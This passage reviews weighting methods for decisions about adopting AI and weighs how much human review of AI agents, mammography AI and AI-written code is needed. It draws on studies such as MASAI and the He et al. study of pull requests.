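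With perfectly consistent answers, every entry would be the ratio of two weights, and λ would equal n, the number of criteria. The firm's answers are slightly inconsistent. If capability is three times as important as safeguards, and safeguards are twice as important as oversight, capability should get a 6 against oversight, but the firm said 4. This raises λ to 3.018. The consistency ratio measures the discrepancy:

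CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

CR = CI / RI

RI is the average CI of tables filled with random answers, about 0.58 for three criteria. The firm's CR is 0.016, well below the usual limit of 0.10. If the firm had called capability and oversight equally important, the CR would have been 0.32, and the analyst would have asked it to reconsider.

A low consistency ratio (CR) means that the answers agree with one another, but they can still be wrong. Someone who picked three weights at random and then answered in proportion to them would get a CR of 0.

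For a panel, analysts usually take the geometric mean of the experts' answers to each comparison, which can hide individual inconsistency. Suppose one expert rates capability 3 against safeguards, safeguards 3 against oversight, and oversight 3 against capability. These circular answers have a CR of about 1.15. A second expert reverses every answer and has the same CR. The geometric mean of each pair of answers is 1, so the group's table is perfectly consistent and gives equal weights, though neither expert rated any two criteria as equal. Analysts should therefore check each person's answers before combining them.

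### Readiness for AI in public administration

*Validating an AHP-Based Decision-Support Framework for AI Adoption in Public Administration* (Pevcin, Debelak and Hržica, 2026) uses AHP to weight 13 conditions that make a public body, especially a municipality, ready to adopt AI. The conditions cover technology, organisation, environment and individual attitudes. Fifty-nine experts in fields such as municipal management and digital transformation compared the conditions in pairs, and the researchers combined their answers by geometric mean. They report a consistency ratio (CR) below 0.10 for every group table, but don't report the ratios of individual experts.

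A separate panel of 14 academics and 11 policymakers then assessed the framework. The panel found the criteria relevant and complete, the statements clear and the results useful in practice.

The most influential conditions included voluntariness of use, the intention to use AI, social influence, readiness for change, skills, data and leadership. Pevcin and colleagues don't publish the numerical weights, but some combined weights can be calculated from the scores of one real administration, Organisation 2, which answered "yes" on two conditions, "no" on three and "maybe" on eight. The researchers scored it with both a weighted sum and a weighted product, which gives two equations for two unknowns, the total weight of the "yes" conditions and that of the "no" conditions. The two "yes" conditions, voluntariness of use and the role of the state and citizens, have a combined weight of about 0.23,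 compared with 0.15 under equal weights.

To test stability, the researchers ranked three real organisations and five invented ones by five methods: the weighted sum, the weighted product, a mixture of the two called WASPAS, TOPSIS and a rule-based classification called DEX. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's W of 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement. However, one of the invented organisations answered "yes" to everything and another "no" to everything. Any method that rewards better answers will rank these first and last, possibly with ties, so some of the agreement was inevitable.

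All five methods also used the same weights. Pevcin and colleagues conclude that the stability comes from the organisations' profiles and not from the weights, but their own data show how much the weights matter. The three alternatives in the middle of the ranking have these weighted sums:

| Alternative | Yes | Maybe | No | Total with experts' weights | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
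| Organisation 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0.542 | 0.462 |
| Invented organisation 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.519 | 0.577 |
| Invented organisation 3 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With equal weights, Organisation 2 falls from first to last of the three. Equal weights aren't necessarily better, but this change is as large as the biggest one caused by switching methods. That one occurs with the weighted product, which moves the invented Organisation 3 from last to first. The researchers recommend that future studies compare alternative weightings.

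These weights can't help anyone choose between deployment options, because none of the 13 conditions concerns safeguards or the review of an AI system's work. An administration with willing staff, good data and strong leadership would be as ready to adopt an unsupervised system as a well-supervised one.

### Trustworthy AI in healthcare

*Evaluation of trustworthy artificial intelligent healthcare applications using multi-criteria decision-making approach* (Alsalem, Alamoodi and colleagues, 2024) ranked 50 healthcare applications on seven attributes. Human oversight received the lowest weight, 0.106, and transparency the highest, 0.174.

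The weights come from three experts with academic qualifications and experience of AI in healthcare. Each rated the importance of every attribute from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("extremely important"), rather than comparing attributes in pairs.

| Attribute | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.174 |
| Privacy and data governance | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.169 |
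| Accountability | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.155 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.152 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.137 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.107 |
| Human agency and oversight | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.106 |

The researchers converted the ratings into fuzzy numbers, which are meant to represent the vagueness of words such as "important". They then divided each rating by that expert's total and averaged the results. Without the fuzzy numbers, the same calculation gives 0.173 for transparency and 0.091 for oversight. The method's name includes "zero inconsistency" because it doesn't require comparisons that could contradict one another.

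The published weights have nine decimal places, but they were calculated from 21 whole-number ratings. Transparency and privacy received 13 points each, and transparency ranks first only because its rating of 5 came from the expert who gave the lowest ratings overall. Oversight would have tied with societal well-being if Expert 3 had rated it one point higher.

Alsalem and colleagues tested the ranking by halving each attribute's weight in turn and distributing the removed half among the other attributes. The top-ranked application changed in four of the seven tests, from Application 4 to Application 5 in three and to Application 21 in one.

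The labels of these tests seem to be in reverse order. Application 14 has the highest possible score on accountability and low scores on everything else. It should fall in the ranking when accountability has less weight, but it rises from 32nd to 30th in the test labelled as reducing that weight and falls to 49th in the one labelled as halving the weight of oversight. Applications 8 and 23 score above the minimum only on societal well-being, yet they fall 15 places in the test labelled as reducing the weight of technical robustness. Reversing the labels explains all of these movements. If the labels are reversed, halving the weight of oversight, which is the smallest weight in the study, moves first place from Application 4, which scores 3 out of 5 on oversight, to Application 5, which scores 1.

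### A low weight for oversight

The experts rated how important human agency and oversight are to trustworthy AI in general. Nobody asked them how many results doctors should check, or what would happen if doctors checked fewer, so the weight of 0.106 doesn't show that a hospital can safely manage with few reviewers. The attribute also covers the protection of fundamental rights and the involvement of people in decisions, so an expert who rated it 2 might not have been thinking about review at all.

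The experts also didn't know the range of oversight they were weighting, which swing weighting requires. Of the 50 applications, 45 score 1 on oversight, the lowest score, and the other five score 3. Moving from 1 to 3 on oversight may be worth less than moving from 1 to 5 on transparency, but a hospital deciding whether doctors should review nearly all results or almost none faces a much larger change in oversight.

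A hypothetical clinic has an AI system that produces 200 results a day, of which 3 per cent are wrong, and its doctors correct every error they see. If they check 90 per cent of the results at random, they miss an average of 0.6 errors a day, compared with 5.4 if they check 10 per cent. In a weighted sum with the study's weights and scores from 0 to 1, this reduction in oversight lowers the total by 0.8 × 0.106, or about 0.085. Raising the transparency score by 0.49 offsets this. But clearer explanations don't help doctors catch errors in results they never read, so an average of 5.4 errors a day still reach patients.

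Application 4 came first in the main ranking although it has the lowest possible score on transparency, the attribute with the highest weight. The researchers ranked the applications by CODAS, which measures each one's distance from the worst scores on the list, and Application 4's high scores on other attributes made up for its low transparency score.

### DEMATEL

Experts can also describe how criteria affect one another. The decision-making trial and evaluation laboratory (DEMATEL) is a method for finding which factors in a system are mainly causes and which are mainly effects. Experts usually rate the direct influence of each factor on every other from 0 for none to 4 for very high. Suppose the invoice firm's experts agree on these ratings:

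| Influence of | On capability | On safeguards | On oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Safeguards | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Oversight | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The analyst divides every entry by the largest row or column total, here 5, to get a matrix D. D contains only direct influences. D² contains those that pass through one other factor, D³ those that pass through two, and so on. The total influence is the sum of them all:

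T = D + D² + D³ + … = D(I − D)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Capability has a direct influence of 0.6 on oversight and a total influence of 1.04, partly because capability also affects safeguards, which affect oversight. Each factor's row total in T measures the influence it exerts, and its column total measures the influence it receives.

| Factor | Exerted | Received | Sum | Difference |
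|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.93 | 1.56 | 3.49 | 0.37 |
| Safeguards | 2.05 | 1.20 | 3.24 | 0.85 |
| Oversight | 1.20 | 2.41 | 3.61 | −1.22 |

The last column shows that oversight is mainly an effect, so the firm should look at how much the agent does and how well the filters work before it blames the reviewers. This is a useful way to find factual dependence.

Some analysts turn the sums into weights, which here would be 0.34, 0.31 and 0.35. Oversight gets the highest weight because so much else affects it, although nobody has said that the firm values it most. The usual ratings also have no sign, so harmful and helpful influences of the same strength give the same result. In this example, capability weakens oversight by leaving a smaller share of payments reviewed, but the weights would be the same if it strengthened oversight equally.

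### A small network

The analytic network process (ANP), Saaty's extension of AHP, derives weights from a matrix of influences. For each criterion, experts judge which others influence it more and by how much. The answers for one criterion form a column that sums to 1. The invoice firm might get this matrix:

| Source of influence | On capability | On safeguards | On oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
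| Capability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Safeguards | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Oversight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The analyst multiplies this matrix by any starting weights and repeats the step with the result. If the weights start out equal, the first multiplication gives 0.400 for capability, 0.267 for safeguards and 0.333 for oversight, and the second gives 0.413, 0.247 and 0.340. The weights settle at 0.418, 0.236 and 0.345, and further multiplication doesn't change them. A criterion therefore gets a high weight by influencing other criteria that have high weights.

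With these weights, the firm's three deployment options score 0.625 for Wide, 0.623 for Narrow and 0.600 for Medium. Wide leads Narrow by less than 0.003, down from 0.015 under the original weights. If the experts moved 0.01 of the influence on capability from capability itself to oversight, Narrow would rank first with 0.625 to Wide's 0.622.

Although the criteria influence one another in the network, the firm still calculates the final total as a weighted sum. An extra 0.05 of capability adds 0.021 to any option's total, whether staff check nearly all of the agent's payments or very few. Unlike a Choquet integral, the network can't represent the view that capability is worth more when people can check it. Medium still can't come first under any set of weights.

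The network can count an effect twice if experts raise a criterion's weight because of an influence already built into the scores. Wide's low oversight score, for example, already reflects the number of payments the agent makes.

### Generative AI in companies

Alcalá, de Nicolas and colleagues applied ANP to the adoption of generative AI in *A Multi-Criteria and Empirical Study for Determining the Influencing Factors* (2026). Together with three experts in AI and business, they selected 13 factors in three groups: technology and business, organisation, and environment. The experts then marked which factors influence which others, and the researchers kept the 74 links that at least two experts had marked.

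Twelve senior technology managers from companies in Spain judged the strength of these links for their own sectors. Each made seven comparisons between groups and 64 between factors. If a table had a consistency ratio above 0.10, the researchers reviewed it with the manager who had completed it. They also showed all the managers their own results, which the managers accepted. These individual checks are better than a single consistency ratio for the whole panel.

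Organisational factors received the highest weights in the combined results. Culture had a weight of 0.18, governance 0.15, organisational structure 0.14 and company size 0.13. Business processes followed with 0.12, and the risk of adoption had 0.07. The lowest weights were 0.02 for data and IT infrastructure, 0.02 for the network of outside partners, and 0.01 for the risk of not adopting.

The managers disagreed in ways the average weights don't show. Nine of the 12 gave most weight to the organisational group, but those from education and car manufacturing put the environmental group first, and the one from IT consultancy put technology and business first. A school that adopted the average weights would be using priorities that the panel's only education manager didn't share.

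Some of the weights also depend more on the map of links than on the managers' judgements. Data and IT infrastructure has a link to only one other factor, business processes, so its weight can't exceed that of business processes, however important the managers think data is. Company size, by contrast, has links to 11 factors.

Alcalá and colleagues report that company size has an influence of 0.667 on public policy and suggest that policymakers could tailor rules to companies of different sizes. But size was the only organisational factor that the map linked to public policy, so it received the organisational group's whole influence of 0.667 without any manager comparing its influence on policy with that of another organisational factor.

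The researchers warn that a low weight doesn't make a factor irrelevant, since the weights only rank the 13 factors against one another. They expect many companies to have difficulties because their data and infrastructure are not mature enough, even though this factor has a weight of just 0.02.

In this study, governance includes responsibilities and rules for the correct use of generative AI. Its weight of 0.15 reflects how strongly the managers think it influences adoption. A company choosing between an agent that acts alone and one that needs approval would still have to estimate how many errors each lets through.

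### Measures against hidden AI use in consulting

Weights can also come from survey data. Mizrak, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, surveyed 564 employees of consulting and professional-service firms in Türkiye about whether they conceal their use of generative AI. They ranked eight measures that managers could take, using nine criteria such as employees' anxiety about disclosure, their fear of seeming less competent and the clarity of AI policies.

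Half of each criterion's weight reflected how strongly it was associated with concealment in a statistical model, and the other half reflected how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's predictions. Anxiety about disclosure received a weight of 0.273 and fear of seeming less competent received 0.229. The two models sometimes produced very different weights. Emotional intelligence had a weight of 0.090 in the statistical model, which counted its indirect effects through anxiety, but only 0.003 in the machine-learning model.

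The researchers scored how directly each measure addresses each criterion, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and combined the scores with a Choquet integral. A system for disclosing AI use without punishment came first with 0.760. Psychological safety training followed with 0.615, AI training for managers with 0.613 and guidelines for responsible use with 0.611. The other four measures, in descending order, were a protocol for transparency with clients, a clear disclosure policy, secure official tools and training in checking AI output.

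An additive model gave the same order except that the guidelines moved ahead of the managers' training. Interactions made up only about 12 per cent of the total weight in the Choquet integral, and the two measures that changed places were almost tied. Changing a measure's anxiety score by a single step of 0.25 shifts its overall score in the additive model by about 0.07, far more than the 0.002 gap between the two measures.

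The interactions also came from the predictive model, so they describe how two survey answers together help predict concealment. A preference interaction would instead describe how the value managers place on progress on one criterion depends on the level of another. The researchers allowed only positive interactions, so the model couldn't represent two criteria as partial substitutes.

The top-ranked measure stayed first in every simulation run when the scores varied by up to 0.10, and in 85 per cent of runs when they varied by up to 0.25. But Mizrak and colleagues assumed the scores themselves, a limitation they state clearly, and they gave this measure the maximum on the two criteria with the most weight. They used no expert panel or field test, so the ranking is a set of priorities under stated assumptions, not evidence that any measure reduces concealment.

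### Entropy and CRITIC

Survey weights at least refer to an outcome that managers care about. Other data-driven methods calculate weights from nothing but the table of options and scores. The entropy method gives more weight to a criterion the more unevenly the options score on it. For each criterion j, the analyst divides every option's score by the total to get shares p, and then calculates:

eⱼ = −(1 / ln m) × (sum over the options of pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ)

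Here m is the number of options. Each criterion's weight is proportional to 1 − e, so a criterion on which all options score the same has e = 1 and gets no weight.

CRITIC (criteria importance through intercriteria correlation) first rescales each criterion so that the worst listed option gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then multiplies each criterion's standard deviation by the sum of 1 − r over the other criteria, where r is the correlation between the two criteria.

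The next table applies these weights to the three agent options and their original scores.

| Source of weights | Capability | Safeguards | Oversight | Wide | Medium | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.635 | 0.600 | 0.620 |
| ANP | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.345 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.623 |
| Entropy | 0.401 | 0.014 | 0.585 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.677 |
| CRITIC | 0.463 | 0.275 | 0.261 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.590 |

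Narrow is far ahead with entropy weights, but Wide is ahead with CRITIC weights. Analysts often apply CRITIC weights to the rescaled scores instead, which puts Narrow first again. None of these results depends on the firm's priorities.

Capability gets the most weight under CRITIC because, across these three options, it falls as the other two criteria rise. Oversight gets less because it rises and falls with safeguards. Adding an option with high capability and many reviewers would change these weights, even though the firm's reasons for wanting oversight would be the same.

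Entropy weights also depend on which options are listed. Safeguards get a weight of only 0.014 because the three options have similar safeguard scores (0.60, 0.60 and 0.70). Old, the obsolete agent that every other option dominates, has poor safeguards. Adding it to the list raises the weight of safeguards to 0.226, about 16 times as high, even though the firm cares no more about safeguards than before.

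Swing weights also depend on the range of scores, but the people who set them can decide that a small difference matters a great deal. The entropy method gives a criterion a low weight if its scores differ little, regardless of how much that difference matters. On a fixed scale, this penalises small differences twice, since a gap of 0.10 already adds little to a weighted sum and the low weight reduces it further.

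Entropy and CRITIC can still help an analyst describe the table, for example by showing that two criteria nearly duplicate each other or that one hardly separates the options. Someone then has to check what the scores stand for. If 0.60 on safeguards means that the agent can pay anyone and 0.70 means that it can pay only approved suppliers, that small gap may matter more to the firm than any other difference between the options.

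## Breast screening and code review when reviewers are scarce

An organisation has less need for expert weights if it can estimate how many errors each deployment option lets through and how much harm those errors do. It can then forecast the results of each option as a whole, which accounts for factual dependence, and rank the options by net value. Breast screening and software development provide evidence for such forecasts because both have too few reviewers for the work that needs checking.

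### A formula for missed errors

Suppose a company has an AI agent that handles customers' accounts. It could let the agent take 2,000, 800 or 400 actions a day, and its reviewers can check 400 a day. The expected number of errors that get past both safeguards and reviewers is:

missed errors = N × e × (1 − s) × (1 − d × min(1, R/N))

N is the number of actions a day, and e is the share that are wrong. Safeguards stop a share s of the errors. R is the number of actions reviewers can check a day, and d is the share of errors they catch in the actions they check. The term min(1, R/N) is the share of actions that reviewers check, which can't exceed 1.

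In this invented example, e is 1 per cent, s is 0.5, d is 0.8 and R is 400. At 2,000 actions a day, the agent makes 20 errors and the safeguards stop 10. Reviewers check a fifth of the actions, so they see about two of the other 10 errors and catch 1.6. The remaining 8.4 reach customers. If each action is worth $10 and each missed error costs $5,000, the company gains $20,000 a day and loses $42,000.

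| Actions a day | Value of the work | Missed errors, s = 0.5 | Net value, s = 0.5 | Missed errors, s = 0.9 | Net value, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $20,000 | 8.4 | −$22,000 | 1.68 | $11,600 |
| 800 | $8,000 | 2.4 | −$4,000 | 0.48 | $5,600 |
| 400 | $4,000 | 0.4 | $2,000 | 0.08 | $3,600 |

With the weaker safeguards, the smallest option is best and the largest is worst. Stronger safeguards reverse the whole order, even though the reviewers and the agent's error rate stay the same.

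The reversal happens because reviewers can review only 400 actions a day, so each extra action leaves one more unreviewed. With s at 0.5, an unreviewed action has an expected cost of $5,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = $25 but is worth $10, so the company loses $15 on it. With s at 0.9, the expected cost is $5 and the company gains $5. The company breaks even on an unreviewed action when s is 0.8, and all three options then have a net value of $3,200.

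Below 400 actions a day, reviewers check everything. Even with the weaker safeguards, a reviewed action has an expected cost of $5, so the company gains $5 on each. The best volume is then the number of actions that reviewers can check.

Scoring safeguards separately would hide this. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth $33,600 a day at 2,000 actions, $9,600 at 800 and $1,600 at 400, but a weighted sum would add the same number of points to all three options.

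The company doesn't need to know the exact cost of a missed error, because any estimate between $2,000 and $10,000 gives the same two rankings. With s at 0.5, the smallest option ranks first as long as an error costs more than $2,000, and with s at 0.9, the largest ranks first as long as an error costs less than $10,000.

Better safeguards also make each review less productive. When s is 0.5, 400 reviews catch 1.6 errors a day, saving $8,000, or $20 a review. When s is 0.9, they catch only 0.32 errors, saving $1,600, or $4 a review. A company that pays $10 a review would come out ahead in the first case but lose money in the second. The forecast already includes this substitution, so there is no need to add a negative interaction index like the one in the invoice example.

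Dismissing the reviewers would still be risky, because they may be the first to notice that a safeguard has stopped working. If the company ran 2,000 unreviewed actions a day, a software update that reduced s from 0.9 to 0.5 would turn a gain of $10,000 a day into a loss of $30,000 a day.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that reviewers pick actions at random, but they can catch many more errors by using a good risk score. Suppose the score places 80 per cent of the remaining errors in the riskiest fifth of the actions and 95 per cent in the riskiest half. With s at 0.5, reviewers who start with the riskiest actions then miss 3.6 errors at 2,000 actions a day and 0.96 at 800. The net values become $2,000 for the 2,000-action option and $3,200 for the 800-action option, which now ranks first. The 400-action option stays at $2,000 because reviewers already check every action.

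A second assumption is that safeguards and reviewers fail independently. Suppose half of the agent's errors are obvious and reviewers catch all of them, while the other half are subtle and reviewers catch 60 per cent, for an average of 80 per cent. If the safeguards stop exactly the obvious errors, reviewers see only the subtle ones, so d is 0.6 and the net value at 400 actions falls from $2,000 to zero. A risk score can fail in a similar way if it comes from the agent itself, because the agent may be most confident about the errors it doesn't recognise.

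The formula also holds reviewers' accuracy constant, but reviewers who have too little time, or who rarely see an error, may catch a smaller share of errors. Finally, the formula counts an error as caught even if the reviewer finds it after the money has gone, so d should include only errors that reviewers find in time to act.

### The MASAI trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested using an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

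*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI system, Transpara, scored each mammogram in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7 per cent of the group's mammograms. Radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but were instructed to read the image without them first.

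The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. These are the nearest equivalent to missed errors, although some may have grown after the mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final figures, which complete the results below.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
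|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed to test whether the new arrangement was at most 20 per cent worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 is within that margin. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026)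 reports lower interval cancer rates as a finding, which is stronger than the evidence allows.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (roughly 82 against 93). Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening or later, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, but further follow-up would help show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

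With random review, the formula would predict more missed errors after such a large cut in reading. MASAI avoided that result by sending second readers to the riskiest images and giving radiologists information from the AI. The trial tested both changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the results support replacing many second readings but don't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk images.

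### Cost-effectiveness analysis

A health service can't decide how much to pay for extra accuracy from sensitivity and workload alone. Cost-effectiveness analysis addresses this by forecasting the health effects and cost of each option. Health economists often measure health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one.

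To compare an option with current practice, an analyst can divide its extra cost by its extra QALYs, which gives the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. This is awkward for ranking several options, since a negative ratio can mean either better health at lower cost or worse health at higher cost. Net monetary benefit avoids the problem:

net monetary benefit = λ × QALYs − cost

Here λ is the amount the health service will pay for one QALY. The result is a weighted sum of two criteria, and the weight, λ, is a price. The company's calculation has the same form, with $5,000 as the price of avoiding one missed error.

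Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, used this method to compare four ways of reading mammograms in the UK. They simulated women from their first screening invitation at age 50 until death, and set λ at £20,000. They took their accuracy estimates for the AI arrangements from ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, which used a different AI system from MASAI. The table shows how each arrangement differs from standard care, with the change in net benefit calculated from the other two changes.

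| Who reads the mammogram | Change in QALYs per woman | Change in cost per woman | Change in net benefit | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists (standard care) | 0 | £0 | £0 | 1,545 |
| One radiologist and AI | +0.00019 | −£31 | +£35 | 1,506 |
| Two radiologists and AI | +0.00023 | +£73 | −£68 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | +0.00009 | −£160 | +£161 | 1,535 |

AI alone ranks first, and two radiologists with AI rank last, even though that arrangement has the fewest deaths. The ranking depends almost entirely on cost because the differences in health are tiny. A gain of 0.00023 QALYs is about two hours in full health, worth £4.60 at the threshold.

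Adding one radiologist to AI alone would prevent another 29 deaths per 100,000 women and cost about £128 more per woman. That is roughly £1.3 million per QALY, about 64 times the threshold. Anyone who prefers to keep a radiologist therefore needs a reason beyond the health gains in this model, such as protection against a fault in the AI system that the trial didn't reveal.

The health effect of AI alone is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094. Even the loss at the lower limit is worth only £15, far less than the saving, so AI alone still ranks first. Hill and Roadevin also ran the comparison without AI alone, because they didn't know whether policymakers would consider it feasible. One radiologist with AI then had an 88 per cent chance of being the most cost-effective option.

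### The price of a reader

Hill and Roadevin put the cost of one human reading at £25.11 and the total cost of AI at £5.91 per mammogram. AI alone kept the highest net benefit when they doubled the cost of AI. The price of a human reading may matter more. *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, a conference abstract from a consultancy, uses £4.83 for a human reading in the same English programme. At that price, AI paired with one radiologist would cost more than the human reading it replaces, but AI alone would still cost less than two human readings.

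A cost estimate can also mislead when there are too few people to hire. According to Hill and Roadevin, the UK has 29 per cent fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, and the shortfall could reach 39 per cent by 2029. The English programme performs about 1.95 million mammograms a year, so double reading requires at least 3.9 million readings. If the 29 per cent shortfall applied equally to screening, radiologists could do about 2.8 million, enough to read every mammogram once and about 42 per cent of them a second time. The service couldn't then provide universal double reading, whatever its calculated cost. An analyst would have to compare arrangements that fit the available hours, as the formula for missed errors does with R.

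Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) also reached a favourable result for AI in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, but they used a Markov model, in which simulated women move between health states each year with fixed probabilities. In the model, one radiologist read the mammograms with low AI scores, and two read the riskiest 30 per cent. Compared with double reading, this saved €59,320 and gained 10.8 QALYs per 1,000 women over a lifetime.

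The AI licence cost €20,840, slightly more than the €20,703 saved by fewer readings, so the modelled saving came from earlier diagnosis and therefore cheaper treatment. Lyth and colleagues assumed that both groups had the same total number of cancers, so every extra cancer found at screening meant one fewer interval cancer. This roughly halved the interval cancer rate in the model. In MASAI, whose final results came later, the rate fell by a statistically uncertain 12 per cent. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

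The assumption probably explains much of the difference in health gains between the two studies, although the programmes also differ in the women's ages and how often they attend. The Swedish estimate of 10.8 QALYs per 1,000 women is more than 50 times the UK estimate of 0.19 for one radiologist with AI. An analyst should therefore rerun the Swedish model with the interval cancer rate from MASAI before relying on its result.

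AI looks less attractive when it adds to existing work without replacing any. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, a US modelling study, found that adding AI to three-dimensional mammography gained 3.09 QALYs per 1,000 women but cost $303,279 per QALY. In 98 per cent of the simulations, it was not cost-effective.

False alarms can matter as much as missed cancers. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, AI as the sole first reader, with a radiologist to settle unclear cases, found 372 cancers, while double reading found 343. False alarms rose from 1,761 to 4,097, about 80 for each extra cancer found. The formula for missed errors leaves out false alarms, so a company whose reviewers or filters often block correct actions should subtract the value of that lost work from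 each option.

### A software company that doubled its output

Unlike MASAI's radiologists, many software teams have more work to check because of AI. A developer who wants to change a program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before it becomes part of the program.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. After comparing developers with their colleagues in the same months, the researchers attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to AI. They caution that developers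 chose when and how much to use AI.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
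| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests with a written review also waited longer. The slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company kept up by letting more of its code through without a written review.

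If every approval counted as a review, R would seem to have grown along with the workload. Counting only reviews with a written comment, R grew to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level while N tripled. Reviewers may still read code carefully before approving it without comment, so the true figure could lie between the two.

So far, He and colleagues have found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss many problems, including undiscovered security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain.

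By the formula, quality might have held up because automated review offset the fall in written reviews. If written reviews catch 80 per cent of errors and silent approvals catch none, the fall in written reviews from 39 to 21 per cent would raise the number of missed errors per pull request by about 21 per cent. Automated review could cancel this out by stopping just 17 per cent of the remaining errors. The company may in effect have replaced some oversight capacity with safeguards, but He and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the automated reviewers catch. Even if the rate of missed errors per pull request stayed constant, the total would be about three times as high because there are about three times as many pull requests.

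### Reviewers' accuracy

Review of AI-written code also appears limited in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for pull requests with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. The review rate for "fleet operators", presumably people who direct many AI agents at once, fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

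*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by humans and AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes written by people alone.

These studies measure whether people reviewed the code, and He and colleagues also measure whether they commented. None measures what share of errors the reviewers caught, so they don't establish that accuracy falls as volume grows. He and colleagues cite warnings from older research that people come to rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with what they supervise. Their own results are more mixed. When they compared similar pull requests, AI-written changes received about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes by the same author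 in the same month, and reviewers took about 20 per cent longer over them.

The evidence on trust is similarly uncertain. MASAI's radiologists had instructions to recall women with the highest AI scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women, so they didn't just follow the system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better and perhaps trusted it more. If so, trust improved their accuracy, but the change is small enough to be due to chance. MASAI also reduced the number of readings, so it didn't test what happens when reviewers have more to do.

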